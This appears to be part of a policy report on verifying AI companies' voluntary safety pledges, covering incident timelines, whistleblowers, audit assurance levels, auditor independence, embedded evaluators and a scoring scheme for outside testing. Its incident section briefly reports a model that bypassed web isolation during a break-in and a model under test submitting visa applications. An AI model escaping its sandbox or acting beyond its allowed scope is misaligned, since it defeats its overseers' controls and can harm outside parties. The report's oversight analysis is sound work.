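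*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), describes SB 53 as a law that trusts companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while empowering government bodies to verify their claims. According to the report, California will need to strengthen its evaluation capacity and ensure that companies report enough about serious incidents. The public must rely on officials for some of this checking because companies send incident reports and summaries of internal risks to the state rather than publishing them.

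### Following incidents

An incident can reveal that a safeguard failed. An outsider can record when the incident began, when the company noticed it, and when the company told officials and the public, then compare this timeline with what the company had said about its safeguards. OpenAI disclosed in August 2026 that the model behind the Hugging Face break-in had bypassed a mechanism meant to isolate it from the web (Deutscher, 2026, *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*). Someone who read only OpenAI's safety policies could have learned that it had such barriers, but not that a model could get past them.

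Sometimes the government reveals an incident first. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) cites a State Department spokesman as saying that an Anthropic model under test had submitted visa applications. It also reports that this prompted the first action of the Super Intelligence Force.

The number of incidents a company reports is a poor measure of its safety. Suppose one company has 20 incidents a year and detects and reports half of them, while another has 40 and detects and reports a tenth. The first reports ten and the second four, so the company with more incidents looks safer. An incident also doesn't prove that a company broke a promise, because an honest effort to prevent break-ins can still fail.

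### Listening to employees

Employees may know things that aren't in any public document, such as how much time testers really had. Before relying on an employee's account, a checker should find out whether the employee saw the events directly, and look for documents or a second witness.

The whistleblower's account of OpenAI's rushed testing of GPT-4o in 2024 is one of the clearest examples of a disclosure relevant to the 2023 commitments. Scores based on published documents could not reflect this information. SB 53's employee protections may encourage more disclosures, but an employee who reports to the Attorney General may never speak publicly.

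Any one employee sees only part of a company, and some have grievances. Others keep quiet because speaking up could end their careers, so a lack of complaints is weak evidence that the company is keeping its promises.

### What an audit can add

All these methods depend on information that someone chose or had to disclose, but an auditor can ask for what remains undisclosed. Brundage and colleagues define a frontier AI audit as a rigorous outside check of a developer's safety and security claims, and of its practices against relevant standards, using secure access to non-public information. They want auditors to examine the whole company, because danger also comes from how it stores its weights, makes decisions and uses models internally.

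For the promise to protect model weights, an audit might go like this:

1. The auditor picks a precise claim to check, such as that only employees who need the weights can reach them.
2. The company hands over its access rules, the list of people with access, and the logs of who used it.
3. The auditor interviews staff and tries, under agreed conditions, to reach the weights from an account that shouldn't have access.
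4. The company can correct factual errors in the draft, but the auditor decides on the conclusions.
5. The board receives the full report, and the public gets a version without details that would help thieves.

The more an auditor has to take the company's word, the less the result can be trusted. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance. They recommend the first as a minimum for frontier AI and the second as a near-term goal for the leading developers. The first matches the best current practice, in which auditors still rely heavily on information from the company and can mainly assess a particular system. At the second, auditors see more private information and examine the company more broadly. The third and fourth aren't yet feasible. Only at the fourth could an auditor rule out significant deception by the company, so the audits due under the 2026 Accord can't be expected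 to do that.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Under the Accord, each company hires its own auditor. Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO* that the text doesn't define who is qualified, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. An auditor could therefore help design a company's controls and then assess them, or agree to leave the largest risks out of the audit. Desai runs a firm that sells AI assurance and would probably benefit from stricter standards, but the text does leave these points undefined.

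A company that chooses its own auditor can also shop around for a favorable report, even if every auditor is honest. Suppose auditors' judgments differ, and each auditor has only a 20% chance of approving a company's weak controls. If the company can approach five auditors and publish only a favorable report, its chance of getting one is 1 − 0.8^5, or about 67%, assuming the auditors judge independently.

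Anthropic's first arrangement illustrates the problem of who pays evaluators. In September 2026, it chose the consulting firm Accenture to place evaluators inside Anthropic, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will pay for the evaluation directly, although it said that pooled or government funding would be better. Neither kind of funding exists yet. Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

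A month later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) set out the company's own criteria for evaluators. They need expertise and shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture has many other clients, so losing Anthropic's fees would hurt it less than a small evaluator. But Accenture relies on Anthropic's product and earns money by helping businesses deploy AI, which gives it an interest in customers trusting the models it examines.

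As safeguards, Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors disclose their financial relationships, work under standard terms that make it harder for companies to shop around for auditors, and wait before moving between auditing and industry. They also suggest a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation under government-approved standards. Its model would be the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the auditors of US public companies.

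The companies may prefer a body of their own. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly planning a Standards Authority for Frontier AI, modeled on FINRA, the self-regulatory body for US brokers (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). Common standards would make audits easier to compare, but FINRA works under a federal regulator that can overrule it, and frontier AI has no such regulator.

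### What the first evaluators do

In October 2026, Anthropic named METR, Accenture and SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, as its evaluators and said it was in early talks with others, including Hugging Face. Anthropic mentioned its signature on the Accord in the same announcement, which makes these three the first evaluators with a clear connection to the agreement.

Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will red-team Anthropic's models, assess their alignment and test their safeguards. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes the evaluators' access as comparable to an employee's. They can watch a model develop during training, follow decisions about its release and talk to staff. Anthropic expects embedded evaluators to verify that it is keeping its safety commitments. That could include the 2023 pledges, although the Accord doesn't require it. Anthropic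 acknowledges that no standards exist for what such evaluators should see or how they should report it.

*Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that METR has six people inside Anthropic with similar access, and that the company can't veto their conclusions.

It is less clear whether such work meets the Accord's requirements. Under the Accord, an outside auditor or evaluator is to assess whether a company's controls are working, Mascellino reported. In its December statement, the White House said the job was to "monitor model safety", according to The Jerusalem Post. Someone who monitors a model may catch it behaving dangerously, while someone who assesses controls checks whether the company would have caught that behavior itself. A company could hire someone for either task and argue that it had met the December deadline.

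### Secrecy

METR's first report under the new access came out on 5 November 2026 and examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic had the right to remove any information that wasn't already public. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

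The contract let METR disclose that Anthropic had made cuts and whether those cuts affected METR's findings. METR used this right to publish a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, which is much better than not knowing that anything was cut.

Outsiders still can't check METR's reasoning, which matters here because the hidden evidence was hard to interpret. METR noted that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were quite uncertain about it. Another group of experts might have read the same evidence differently. If a second evaluator could see the full file, outsiders could at least learn whether two independent groups agreed.

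The Accord offers the public even less, because the auditor reports to a committee of the company's board. In August 2026 the White House also decided not to publish a framework for evaluating AI models that it had reviewed with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others, according to Fortune (2026). Without it, outsiders can't judge whether a company's auditor applies a stricter or looser test than the government.

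Even a fully public audit soon goes out of date. Krywko writes in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. Brundage and colleagues warn that a finding can become misleading within days or weeks. They recommend that each report state the conditions under which it remains valid and expire automatically when those conditions change, such as when the company releases a new model.

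### Matching methods to commitments

The table pairs each commitment with the most useful methods available to an outsider.

| Commitment | Most useful methods | What usually stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Testers' accounts and SB 53 release reports | How thorough the tests were, and any that nobody published |
| Information sharing | Membership lists of forums, and the timelines of known incidents | What companies actually tell one another and the government |
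| Model weights | Audits | Nearly everything, unless a theft or an employee reveals it |
| Bounties | Archived program rules, and the experience of people who report flaws | Flaws the company dismissed |
| Marking content | Generating pictures and sound, and running the company's own detection tool on them | How well the marks survive deliberate attempts to remove them, unless someone tests this too |
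| Public reports | Matching dates and comparing contents | Results the company left out |
| Research on risks to society | Lists of publications | Budgets, and whether the research affects decisions |
| Help with society's problems | Announcements and project results | Whether the company would have done the work anyway |

An outsider without access can do little to check pledges on information sharing and model weights. The verifiable disclosures that Wang and colleagues recommend would help. For example, a company could publish how many warnings it sent to other developers each year without revealing what they contained, and an auditor could confirm the number.

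### Checking one commitment from start to finish

The promise of outside testing is a useful example because the evidence for it is neither complete nor absent.

1. *Fix the wording.* The 2023 commitments promise red-teaming by outside experts as well as by staff. A checker can turn this into a narrower yes-or-no question: did at least one expert from outside the company test this model, for at least one of the listed dangers, before the public could use it?
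2. *Define the evidence.* A dated account by the tester counts. So does a company report that names the tester, the model and the time of the tests. A general statement about working with experts doesn't count, and neither do tests of an earlier model.
3. *Set the baseline.* The checker scores the releases from the year before 20 January 2025 in the same way as those after it.
4. *List the releases.* The list should be complete before anyone looks at the evidence. It should include models that the company considers outside the pledge, as OpenAI might with GPT-4.1, with a note of the dispute.
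5. *Collect the documents.* For each model, the checker saves dated copies of the release announcement, the safety report, the safety framework then in force and anything the testers published.
6. *Assign a result.* Two people should do this separately and then compare their answers.

There are four possible results:

| Result | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Kept | Dated evidence shows that an outsider tested the model before release |
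| Changed openly | The company had publicly withdrawn or narrowed the promise before the release, so that it no longer covered the model |
| Broken | The promise still applied, and there is positive evidence that no outsider tested the model in time, such as an admission in the company's own report |
| Cannot be determined | The evidence doesn't support any of the other three |

If a company deletes the promise without announcing it, the checker should keep scoring the company against the old wording, because the company hasn't openly changed its promise.

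Two months after ChatGPT Agent came out, OpenAI announced that CAISI had found two flaws in it. This proves that outsiders tested the product, but not that they did so before its release. A checker would need the dates of the tests, from the product's safety report or from CAISI, before rating the pledge "kept".

Results can also change. Someone who scored Gemini 2.5 Pro on its release day would have found no safety report and should have chosen "cannot be determined". The report appeared three weeks later and might have supplied the missing evidence.

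The fourth result matters most when someone adds up the scores. Suppose an invented company has this record:

| Period | Releases | Kept | Changed openly | Broken | Cannot be determined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year before the withdrawal | 8 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Since the withdrawal | 10 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

If the checker counts silence as failure, the share of releases with outside testing falls from 75% before the government left to 50% after. If the checker counts silence as success and the open change as a release without testing, the share falls from 100% to 80%. If the checker leaves out the unclear cases, it falls from 100% to 71%. With all three shortcuts, the company appears to have got worse after the government left.

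According to the record, the share of models that got outside testing was between 75% and 100% before the withdrawal and between 50% and 80% after it. A decline is likely but not certain, because the ranges overlap. If the company skipped outside testing for both of the unclear models in the first period but arranged it for all three in the second, the share rose from 75% to 80%. The company certainly broke its promise once and openly narrowed it once.

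New evidence would narrow these ranges. SB 53 requires release reports from large developers, which should help, so checkers should need the fourth result less often for those companies. It may remain the most common result for signatories that SB 53 doesn't cover.
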